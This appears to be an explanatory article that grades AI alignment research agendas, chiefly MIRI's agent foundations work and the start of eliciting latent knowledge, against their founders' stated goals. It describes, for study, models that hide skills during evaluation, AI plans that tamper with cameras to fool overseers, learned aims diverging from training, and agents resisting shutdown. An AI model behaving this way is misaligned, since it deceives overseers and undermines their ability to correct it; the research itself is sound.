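# Technical AI alignment agendas judged against their own stated goals

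## What a research agenda promises and how to tell whether it delivered

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Since about 2014, several groups of researchers have written agendas for it, each a research programme with a written goal, a method and people working on it. Five of these have records long enough to judge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, began agent foundations, the attempt to define a reliable, goal-directed reasoner mathematically before anyone builds one. Researchers on eliciting latent knowledge want to get an AI system to report what it represents internally, even where people cannot check the answer. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided, including debate, in which two AI systems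 argue before a weaker judge. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained system, and some of its practitioners have hoped to list everything the system represents. Researchers on adversarial robustness try to build systems that still answer correctly when somebody alters the input to fool them.

Alongside this research, laws, standards, agreements and company policies constrain how people build and use AI. These make up AI governance, and many observers are pessimistic about it because its rules tend to arrive late or end up weaker than planned. Technical agendas have seldom been judged this way. Doing so requires some machine learning vocabulary and a consistent way to compare what people promised with what they delivered.

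### Networks, training and tests

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums. The weights stay the same for every input, while the layers' outputs, called activations, change with the input. Anyone who has the weights can reproduce every calculation, but the weights have no labels explaining what each one is for.

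Engineers start with random weights, run the network on examples and compute a loss L, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Gradient descent then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, to w − η·∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and η sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions the network does well on the examples, using methods that nobody designed.

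A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing. Chatbot developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions, each earns a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The reward may come from a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Alignment becomes a problem because training favours whatever scores well. If a human rater cannot spot the error in a long, persuasive argument, that argument earns as much reward as a sound one.

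Tests after training cover only some of the situations a system will meet. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. Testing it on more photographs like these won't show whether it learned to detect cows or grass, because both methods would score nearly the same. A photograph of a cow on a beach could help show which it learned. Some language models can also tell a test from ordinary use. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the latest edition of a yearly catalogue of the field, includes an agenda devoted to measuring this ability, since a model that has it might hide dangerous skills during an evaluation.

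For this reason it matters whether a claim is average-case or worst-case. An average-case claim bounds the expected loss on inputs x drawn from some distribution D: E[L(x)] ≤ ε. A worst-case claim bounds the loss on every input x in some set S: L(x) ≤ ε. A worst-case guarantee can also cover a class of models, in which case a method has to work on every model in the class, including any that training has made deceptive.

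Suppose a company tries three million typical requests on a model and sees no harmful answer. It can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such requests is below about one in a million, because n clean trials give an upper bound of roughly 3/n. This is a good average-case claim, but at a billion requests a day it still allows up to about a thousand harmful answers daily, and it no longer applies once users begin to ask for different things. It also doesn't cover an attacker, who searches for requests that fail and needs only one. Only a worst-case claim does, and researchers can usually prove such claims only for sets S much smaller than they would like.

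The two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post of openly impressionistic judgements, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable. They have improved on several measures, including compliance with written specifications of how a model should behave. However, adversarial robustness remains unsolved, and the post rates the overall gains as too small for the higher stakes.

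Arb Research uses "worst-case" in another sense, for agendas meant to help if alignment turns out to be very hard, with power-seeking and deception common among AI systems. Such an agenda need not guarantee anything about a set of inputs.

### Stated goals, outputs and by-products

An agenda's stated goal is what its founders originally wrote that it would achieve. The most useful records give an author, a date and a deadline. OpenAI gave all three on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find a way to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people, and the company pledged it a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) recounts that both leaders left in May 2024 and that the plan ended with their departure. Arb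 Research's 2025 edition noted no named successor.

Most agendas are harder to check. Arb Research gives most entries a "theory of change", a short summary of how the work should lead to safer AI, but these rarely include dates. For agent foundations, the last step is for researchers to use their theory to "eventually design safe architectures". The entry on heuristic explanations, which are formal but unproven accounts of why a network behaves as it does, has an exact criterion: predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from running it on samples. The criterion has no target year, and Arb Research calls it the "current goalpost", which suggests that there were earlier ones. The same entry describes the aims under debate as "necessary but probably not sufficient". These are second-hand summaries, so the founding documents take precedence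 wherever the two differ.

Outputs are the papers, theorems, datasets and tools that researchers produce while working toward a goal. For the year to November 2025, Arb Research lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, a technique for splitting a network's activations into interpretable parts, and 9 under extracting latent knowledge. These counts show where researchers were busy, but not which group came closer to its aim. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, cautions that "activity is not the same as progress".

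A by-product is a useful result that was not the stated goal. For example, researchers might build a tool to list every feature of a network, and engineers might use it to track down one fault. Finding the fault is a by-product, and the list remains unfinished.

Researchers often report outputs because the goal itself is hard to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied whether AI systems could do alignment research by proposing training methods and data. They acknowledged that progress toward aligned AI is hard to measure and used public benchmarks for ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. This is a solid result for those ten failures, but how much closer it brings an aligned system depends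 on how much of alignment they cover, which the benchmarks don't measure.

### Five grades

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Goal met | Researchers delivered what the founders promised, for the systems the founders had in view |
| Met in a restricted setting | The result holds under narrower conditions than the founders promised, such as small networks, toy tasks or an extra assumption in a proof |
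| Only by-products | The promised result has not arrived, but the work has yielded something useful for another purpose |
| Goal replaced | Researchers kept the programme going and wrote down a different aim |
| Abandoned | The people pursuing the goal stopped before they reached it |

Each goal is graded as its founders first wrote it. When researchers adopt a new goal, the old one counts as replaced and the new one is graded separately. Superalignment's four-year goal counts as abandoned, even if people at OpenAI continued some of the same experiments under other names.

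The scale favors modest promises. A team that promised a benchmark and published it scores higher than a team that promised to solve alignment and got a tenth of the way, though the second may have done far more good. Grades measure how reliably a written promise predicted what followed, so they cannot rank agendas by worth. People also criticize governance for making promises that are a poor guide to what follows.

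### Three hard cases

Researchers sometimes set out to make a method work and end up showing that it cannot. This partly happened in work on debate with the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest system builds an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. A refutation arguably deserves a high grade, since it warns developers off a bad method and saves other researchers years. But if every refutation counted as reaching the goal, no agenda could fail, so the grade has to depend on what the founders promised. If they promised to find out whether a method works, a disproof meets the goal. If they promised a working method, the disproof is a by-product, possibly a very valuable one, and the final grade depends on what the researchers did next. The grade should also reflect how much the result rules out, because the failure of one version of a method does not rule out the others.

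When a research goal has no date, its supporters can always ask for more time and its critics can declare failure whenever they like. The supporters are sometimes right, as with Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. A workable compromise is to grade what exists in December 2026 and state how long people have been trying, since "only by-products" means something different after two years than after twelve. Alignment goals also have an implicit deadline that Fermat's theorem lacked, because a method for keeping very capable AI under control is of little use if it arrives after the AI does.

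An agenda is hardest to grade when it produces a correct theory of a kind of AI that nobody built. Theorems about idealised reasoners remain true even though the systems now in use were trained by gradient descent on text. If the founder promised only theorems, the agenda met its goal. If the theorems were supposed to make real systems safe, the grade depends on whether any real system satisfies their assumptions. If some do, the agenda met its goal in a restricted setting; if none does, the theorems are by-products. That verdict could change in either direction as the technology changes. One agenda in the list that Arb Research compiled starts from the opposite worry, that today's interpretability methods assume linear algebra on graphics chips and will not transfer if later AI runs on something else.

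### Who does the judging

Researchers know their own work best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad assessment. They can let a deadline pass without comment or present a by-product as the original goal. Some judge themselves harshly, as MIRI did when it admitted that its programme had failed. Their assessment also depends on how hard they think alignment is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported in 2026 that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current methods to suffice. It also reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. An unfinished agenda will tend to look unnecessary to someone who thinks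 alignment is nearly solved and like a failure to someone who thinks it is hard.

Funders read proposals and progress reports that outsiders don't see, but they also picked the projects, so a finding of failure reflects on their own judgement. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for Arb Research's 2025 Shallow review, which covers many agendas that Coefficient Giving also supports. Arb Research discloses the funding, but its review is still likely to be gentler than one by a hostile auditor.

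Outside reviewers have less at stake and less knowledge. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its catalogue, worked from public information, and said its team specialised in almost none of the topics. It asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew. This catches errors but leaves much of the checking to people in the field under review, and some errors still got through. A commenter from AE Studio, a company listed in the catalogue, pointed out that its entry gave three of the company's papers titles that do not exist, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique that nobody appears to have written. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the titles and the critique. Arb Research describes genuine technical critiques as "somewhat rare", so a reviewer in a hurry has little independent criticism to draw on.

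### What the Shallow reviews record

The series began in 2023 and is the closest thing the field has to a register. The 2025 edition covers about 70 agendas with roughly 800 links, up from about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Part of that increase comes from a more thorough search, since Arb Research estimates that the field grows by only around 20% a year. The companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 that bear on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

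The definition of an agenda is loose. Arb Research groups papers by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Its 2024 review excludes research without a manifesto but includes the largest effort, "iterative alignment", in which company teams repeatedly adjust a model's outputs through further training. The reviewers estimated that more than 1,000 people worked on this, called it a "non-agenda" and had to supply a theory of change themselves. Because it has no written goal, it cannot receive any of the five grades.

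The end of an agenda gets far less attention than its beginning. Each edition has a "graveyard" for dead work. The one in *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the 2023 edition, has about seventeen entries, several with question marks. The entry for "Logical inductors", a MIRI theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, is two words long and gives no date or reason. Debate is listed because it had changed its name. The 2024 graveyard includes MIRI's agent foundations group, with a note that some of its members continued elsewhere, and lists only "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team as dead. The 2025 list is a few lines long and includes half of FAIR, an AI research laboratory at Meta.

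By then both agent foundations and debate had active entries again. A team can dissolve or a label can go out of use while other people keep working toward the same goal, and the graveyards mix these events together. The reviewers also move an agenda there when it becomes inactive, so a group that reached its goal and disbanded would be listed with one that gave up. To tell them apart, a reader has to go back to what the researchers themselves published.

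## Agent foundations at MIRI from 2014 to 2026

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the danger of machines smarter than people. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematical research. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explained the purpose of this research.

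MIRI's researchers argued that testing alone could never justify trusting a machine smarter than its designers, because such a machine may find plans that no tester imagined. Designers would also need to understand formally why the system should behave well, which meant having a precise statement of the problem to be solved and an explanation of why the system will solve it. The explanation had to wait for a working design, but they thought work on the problem statement could start at once.

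Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no purely mechanical device could play chess, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not follow necessarily from the position. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that lists every possible continuation as a branching tree and works back from the finished games to the best move. The full tree is too large to build, but programmers who understand the idea can say what their shortcuts approximate, which gives them grounds for trusting those shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar theoretical foundation for general intelligence before anyone built a machine smarter than people.

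In its 2014 agenda, MIRI said it expected its research to make aligned systems easier to build. It gave no date, doubted whether all the problems could be fully solved, and accepted that the work might turn out to be irrelevant. The agenda can still be judged on whether anyone solved the problems it listed and whether the theory was ready before the AI systems it was meant to help align.

### The six problems

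Four of the problems concern how an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, can reason reliably.

An agent needs a model of a world that contains the agent itself. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives the simpler ones more weight. His predictor sits outside the world and receives observations through a fixed channel, whereas a real machine is a physical part of the world it predicts. Soares and Fallenstein cited a search algorithm that was meant to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. That solution would not have existed in a simulation of the board. They asked what the learning problem is for an agent inside its environment. They also asked how the agent could find the things its designers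 care about in its own model. For example, the designers might describe diamonds in terms of atoms, while the machine comes to describe the world in some other way.

Decision theory is the study of what makes one available action better than another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose an agent plays this game against an exact copy of itself. The two will choose alike, and both would do better if both cooperated. Standard causal reasoning still recommends defecting, because it treats the copy's choice as fixed. To reason properly, the agent has to ask what would follow if its program returned an answer that it does not in fact return. Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for that, and they pointed out that the question gets harder if the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches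 the agent only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a calculation that one hasn't had time to do. Ordinary probability theory covers ignorance of facts, such as how a coin landed, but assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI wanted to give mathematical sentences sensible probabilities that a reasoner with limited time could at least approximate.

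The last of the four, Vingean reflection, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. An agent that builds a smarter successor, or upgrades itself, has to trust the result without working out in advance everything it will do. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on proofs therefore cannot simply conclude that its successor is sound just because they reason the same way.

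The other two problems are error tolerance and value specification. Error tolerance means that an agent built with mistakes in it should let people correct them. In the standard toy version, the designer needs preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to press the button itself or stop others from pressing it. Value specification means getting an agent to learn what its operators want. If the training examples label happy people "good", the simplest lesson may be to build mechanical dolls that look happy. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted systems that could notice what their examples leave open and ask about it.

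### Logical induction

MIRI's best result came in 2016 and concerns logical uncertainty. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner that obeys these laws must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating any digits of π.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this impossible standard with a market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A slow theorem prover keeps adding proved sentences to a list Dₙ. Traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell based on the prices. An efficient trader works out its trades for day n in time polynomial in n, though *A Formal Approach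 to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that the definition does not depend on that exact limit.

Let Tᵢ be a trader's trades on day i, and let W be any assignment of truth values to sentences, provided the theorems in Dₙ have not ruled out that assignment. Then W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the value of the trader's holdings if W is correct. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every n and every W, have a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader can lose only a limited amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

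A trader can profit from logically inconsistent prices without knowing any mathematics. If φ and not-φ together cost 90 cents, the trader can buy both and collect a dollar, whatever φ is about. Prices that no trader of this kind can exploit must therefore respect many logical relationships.

The main theorem is that for any theorem prover of this kind, a computable logical inductor exists. The proof is a recipe:

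1. List every efficient trader, by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit.
2. Run each trader under budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, cutting back any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. Merge them all into one firm, in which trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). If any single efficient trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
4. On each day n, search for prices at which the firm's trades gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices exist because traders have to respond smoothly to prices. If the firm is eager to buy, the price can rise until it stops buying or until a share costs $1 and cannot make a profit.

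The firm's total winnings then stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. So the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

The digits of π illustrate the benefit. Suppose the sentences being priced are "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no known method can compute the digit by day n. The theorem prover will eventually prove or disprove each sentence, and that sentence's price will then go to $0 or $1. Until then, the sensible price is 10 cents.

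Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n keeps dipping below 7 cents. A trader can buy whenever the price is under 8.5 cents, holding no more than one share's worth of unsettled sentences at a time. An early run of misses may cost it more than a dollar, but in the long run about a tenth of its shares pay out, so its total losses stay limited. Every thousand shares cost at most $85 and bring in about $100. In the formal proof, with ε as the size of the dip (3 cents here), the trader's holdings after N shares are eventually worth at least −1 + (ε/4)·N dollars. If the dips never stop, N and the profit grow without limit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. Similarly, a trader can profit by selling if the price keeps rising above 13 cents. So the price on day n settles at 10 cents. The argument assumes that no efficient strategy can pick out digits that are 7s more or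 less often than one time in ten.

Garrabrant and colleagues called logical induction a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of reasoning. Their algorithm runs a brute-force search against a growing set of simulated traders, and its good properties are guaranteed only in the limit. They also proved that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly sure of a provable sentence. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no general method can do. They compared their result with Solomonoff's theory, which also cannot be run in practice, but whose method of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. The work also drew interest outside AI safety. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post on a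 blog for mathematicians, presented it as a treatment of what number theorists already do informally when they assign probabilities to unproved statements.

### A funder's review

Also in 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy put the agenda through an unusually thorough outside review to help decide how much to give MIRI. MIRI picked five of its best recent results, four of which were written up as papers. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the papers, two to each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed them. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

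Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress". Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper on theorem provers that reason about themselves. The advisers thought the total output was about what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks from AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ten years later, the most capable systems are deep-learning systems.

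Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It called its judgement of the research's relevance tentative, because few people were qualified to assess the work and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early part in describing the alignment problem.

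No outside reviewer saw logical induction, the most important of the five results under review, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Dewey and Christiano judged it from a presentation.

Soares (2016) replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* and conceded that two of the papers were not compelling on their own. He was interested in the clash between their methods. One respected logical relationships between sentences and the other learned statistical patterns, and the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. He thought the real disagreement was about two other questions. He expected aligning a very capable system without a principled theory of its reasoning to be much harder than the advisers expected, and he thought basic research had a better chance than they did of changing what kind of AI people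 would build first.

One adviser raised an objection that applies to logical induction. A guarantee about what a reasoner will eventually believe does not rule out bad beliefs now. A system could be certain of an unproved falsehood, as long as more computing time would correct it, but a safety engineer needs to know how a fixed system behaves with finite computing resources. Soares answered that he was using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in the theory of good reasoning. This is a fair defence of the research, but it does not answer the engineer's question.

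In 2017 Dewey estimated that if the work on reliable reasoning matured and little other alignment research happened, it had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He cut this to 10% to allow for the other research that was likely to happen. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or design a real one, and he expected more from training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still thought a 10% chance justified supporting some of the work, since hardly anyone else would do it. Soares replied that small early choices can cause problems for decades, citing the C programming language, whose way of marking the end of a piece of text still causes security holes.

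### The private research of 2017 to 2020

MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) outlined the new directions. The researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be as broadly useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start. They wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their ideas, and kept the technical details private by default.

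The same document restated the purpose of all MIRI's research as "deconfusion", which Soares, by then executive director, described as learning to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". On this account, solving a problem gives future builders a clear view of what they are facing but does not directly tell them how to build a safe machine. This goal is close to the 2014 one but harder to check, because an outsider can test whether a theorem holds more easily than whether somebody is less confused.

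By then MIRI had also grouped its older problems under the name embedded agency, the study of reasoners that have no sharp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, have to reason about themselves, and may contain parts that work against each other. An agent acting in the real world faces all of these difficulties, while a chess program faces none of them because its whole world is a board that it can represent exactly.

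In 2018 MIRI's staff wrote that none of them expected the new research to die out soon. Two years later MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory, but he said progress had been too slow for the time he thought remained before artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue the work.

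This admission applied to the private directions of 2017, though it is sometimes taken to cover everything MIRI did. Agent foundations continued alongside them. Because the private work was kept secret, outsiders can't tell whether its ideas were bad or just unfinished, and other researchers can't learn which paths to avoid. MIRI's public output in 2020 included two new frameworks. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the line between agent and environment depends on how one divides up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

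### The turn to policy in 2024

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the organization's leaders had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI's new objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down that development worldwide (MIRI, 2024).

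After working on technical alignment for longer than almost anyone else, MIRI came to see governance as more promising, though it did not claim that a treaty was likely. Its staff knew the technical work first-hand, and they did not treat the slowness of governments as a reason to continue with mathematics.

At the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI to continue as independent researchers. MIRI described this as parting ways, while Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. More than a month later he still had no funding. The researchers kept their goal but now pursued it outside MIRI. Whether such a change counts as replacing a goal or abandoning it is a question that also applies to other agendas.

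### Grades for the six problems

| Problem | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| World-models for agents inside the world | Only by-products | Researchers have clearer descriptions of the problem and new frameworks for it, but no formal account of learning from inside an environment |
| Decision theory | Met in a restricted setting | MIRI's rules handle the copied prisoner once someone specifies which choices depend on which, but nobody has a general way to work that out |
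| Logical uncertainty | Met in a restricted setting | Logical inductors do much of what the agenda wanted, given unlimited computing time |
| Reasoning about smarter successors | Met in a restricted setting | Logical inductors learn to trust their own later beliefs about mathematics, which falls short of approving a successor's actions |
| Error tolerance | Only by-products | The problem has a name and a clear toy version that other researchers use, but no satisfactory solution |
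| Value specification | Only by-products | Other researchers took up the problem, mostly with methods from machine learning |

Logical uncertainty comes closest to a full success. MIRI's goals included a computable method whose beliefs eventually become consistent and which doesn't rule out arithmetic in advance, and logical induction is such a method. It falls short because Soares and Fallenstein wanted something that a reasoner with limited time could approximate, and there is no way to predict how long a logical inductor needs to reach good beliefs.

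The grade for decision theory is generous. MIRI's researchers developed functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. An agent that follows it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. The researchers also studied programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will. Both approaches depend on knowing how the players' choices are linked, and Soares and Fallenstein had asked for a theory of that link.

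The grade for reasoning about successors could have been higher, but it gives no credit for a proof that other researchers haven't seen and so cannot build on. In 2018 Soares said he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, one of the central problems in this area, and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually". In that year's fundraiser, MIRI still called the paper forthcoming and described its own recent public results in agent foundations as relatively small. The paper was not among the public work that MIRI highlighted in 2020.

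For error tolerance, the first proposed fix for the shutdown problem did not work. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had tried to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone changes its goals. Yudkowsky recalled in his comments for the 2016 review that the original version "completely failed", but he still counted it as progress because anyone who knows how it failed will not repeat the mistake.

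MIRI also did not get the theory it wanted before capable AI systems arrived. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that poorly understood methods might be good enough to produce very capable AI without being good enough to align it. Their warning has held up better than MIRI's plan. As of December 2026, AI systems trained with gradient descent, without that theory, can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

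### Whether it was worth doing

The best case for the work rests largely on its by-products. Despite its doubts, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with clarifying and publicising the alignment problem, and with writing about it in depth from 2001, when few others did. Dewey noted in 2017 that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made the problem a central theme of his work, and that researchers at Russell's centre were publishing on error tolerance and value specification. Dewey also thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward for philosophy, relying mainly on the judgment of a few philosophers who had studied it closely.

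Some of MIRI's ideas also applied to the AI systems that people built. In 2018, MIRI argued that gradient descent could produce a system whose internal aims differ from those it was trained to serve. In the same way, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people use contraception. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, analyzed this risk at length in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Their analysis applies directly to neural networks and does not rely on assumptions about ideal reasoners.

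Another defence, common for basic science, is that nobody can say in advance which theory will matter. MIRI liked the example of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages until James Clerk Maxwell put them into a few equations. But such theory can take decades to become useful, and MIRI's leaders did not think they had decades, so their own timeline counts against the analogy.

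MIRI's agent foundations work seems to have helped most by stating problems clearly enough that other people could see they were unsolved. Yudkowsky expected this, telling Open Philanthropy before its review that most of the benefit would come from getting more people past naive ideas about AI safety, which did not depend on complex mathematics. That supports paying a small group to find and name problems early. It gives weaker support for funding the theorems, and weaker still for funding the private work.

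Agent foundations research continues outside MIRI in smaller efforts. Arb Research's 2025 catalogue again had an active entry for the field, and the members of MIRI's old team left intending to pursue the same questions. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported in mid-2024 that it was continuing work on infra-Bayesianism, including an attempt to use it to interpret quantum physics. It also welcomed a new funding stream from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The infra-Bayesian work was separating from ALTER at the time.

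Logical induction has also had successors. In an ordinary market, a share in a sentence that nobody will ever prove or refute never pays out, so its price is effectively a forecast of whether a proof will appear. One more recent proposal has traders bet instead on a game between a player trying to verify the sentence and a player trying to refute it, which gives the price a meaning even if no proof ever appears. Like logical induction, it is a result about ideal reasoners, and nobody has yet used either to guarantee anything about a language model.

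## Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a model to report what it knows

Paul Christiano, the most optimistic of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, went on to study a problem with the kind of AI that people were building. A neural network may have learned something that its developers badly need to know, and they have no reliable way to get it to report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a long report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem. Like MIRI, they wanted a method that would still work after a large jump in capability, but they started from networks trained by gradient descent instead of an ideal reasoner.

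### The vault and the two reporters

In ARC's example, an AI system defends a vault that holds a diamond while the owner watches through a camera. The system contains a predictor, a network that takes in the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people rate most highly.

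Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show the diamond whatever happens. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search could well choose that sequence. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that fools them all, and ARC did not want safety to depend on the owner's sensors keeping ahead of the owner's own AI.

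The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict what the camera will show. This is latent knowledge, information that affects a model's calculations without appearing in its output. ARC proposed adding a reporter, a second output head that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use scenes so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hope that it stays accurate in harder ones. Two very different reporters would fit this training data equally well. Let z be the predictor's internal state, a the actions and v the predicted video. A direct translator computes T(z), which describes events as the predictor represents them. A human simulator computes H(a, v), which is what a person would conclude after seeing the actions and the video. People get the answer right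 in every training scene, so T(z) = H(a, v) in all of them. The two reporters' answers differ only when the video fools people, and nobody has correct labels for those scenes. If the labellers make a few mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

### The worst-case standard

ARC's stated goal was to find a training strategy that gets an AI to report what it knows, regardless of how gradient descent has structured it internally. The resulting model had to do its original job about as well as before, with about the same amount of compute, since developers might otherwise prefer the unsafe version. Christiano and colleagues limited the goal to plain questions with unambiguous answers. They had no definition of "knows" and relied on clear cases, such as a model that correctly predicts every visible effect of a theft but denies that the theft happened.

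Christiano and colleagues tested ideas on paper in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works inside, and a bad reporter that the strategy might produce there. If the scenario is consistent, the strategy fails, however unlikely the scenario is. To keep the scenarios precise, they usually assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. They agreed that real networks are messier, but thought that a method that works on real networks should also work in this simpler case.

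They gave two reasons for such a harsh test. A method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another, and many ideas can be tried on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. The drawback is that a method can fail the test even if it would have worked on every system anyone goes on to build.

In the report, ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what makes it so difficult. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the outlook.

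### Two proposals and their counterexamples

One proposal was to get better labels from a person who operates the vault and tries to fool other people. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer watching the video considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. The operator labels the scene "tampered". A reporter that copies the observer now gets this scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

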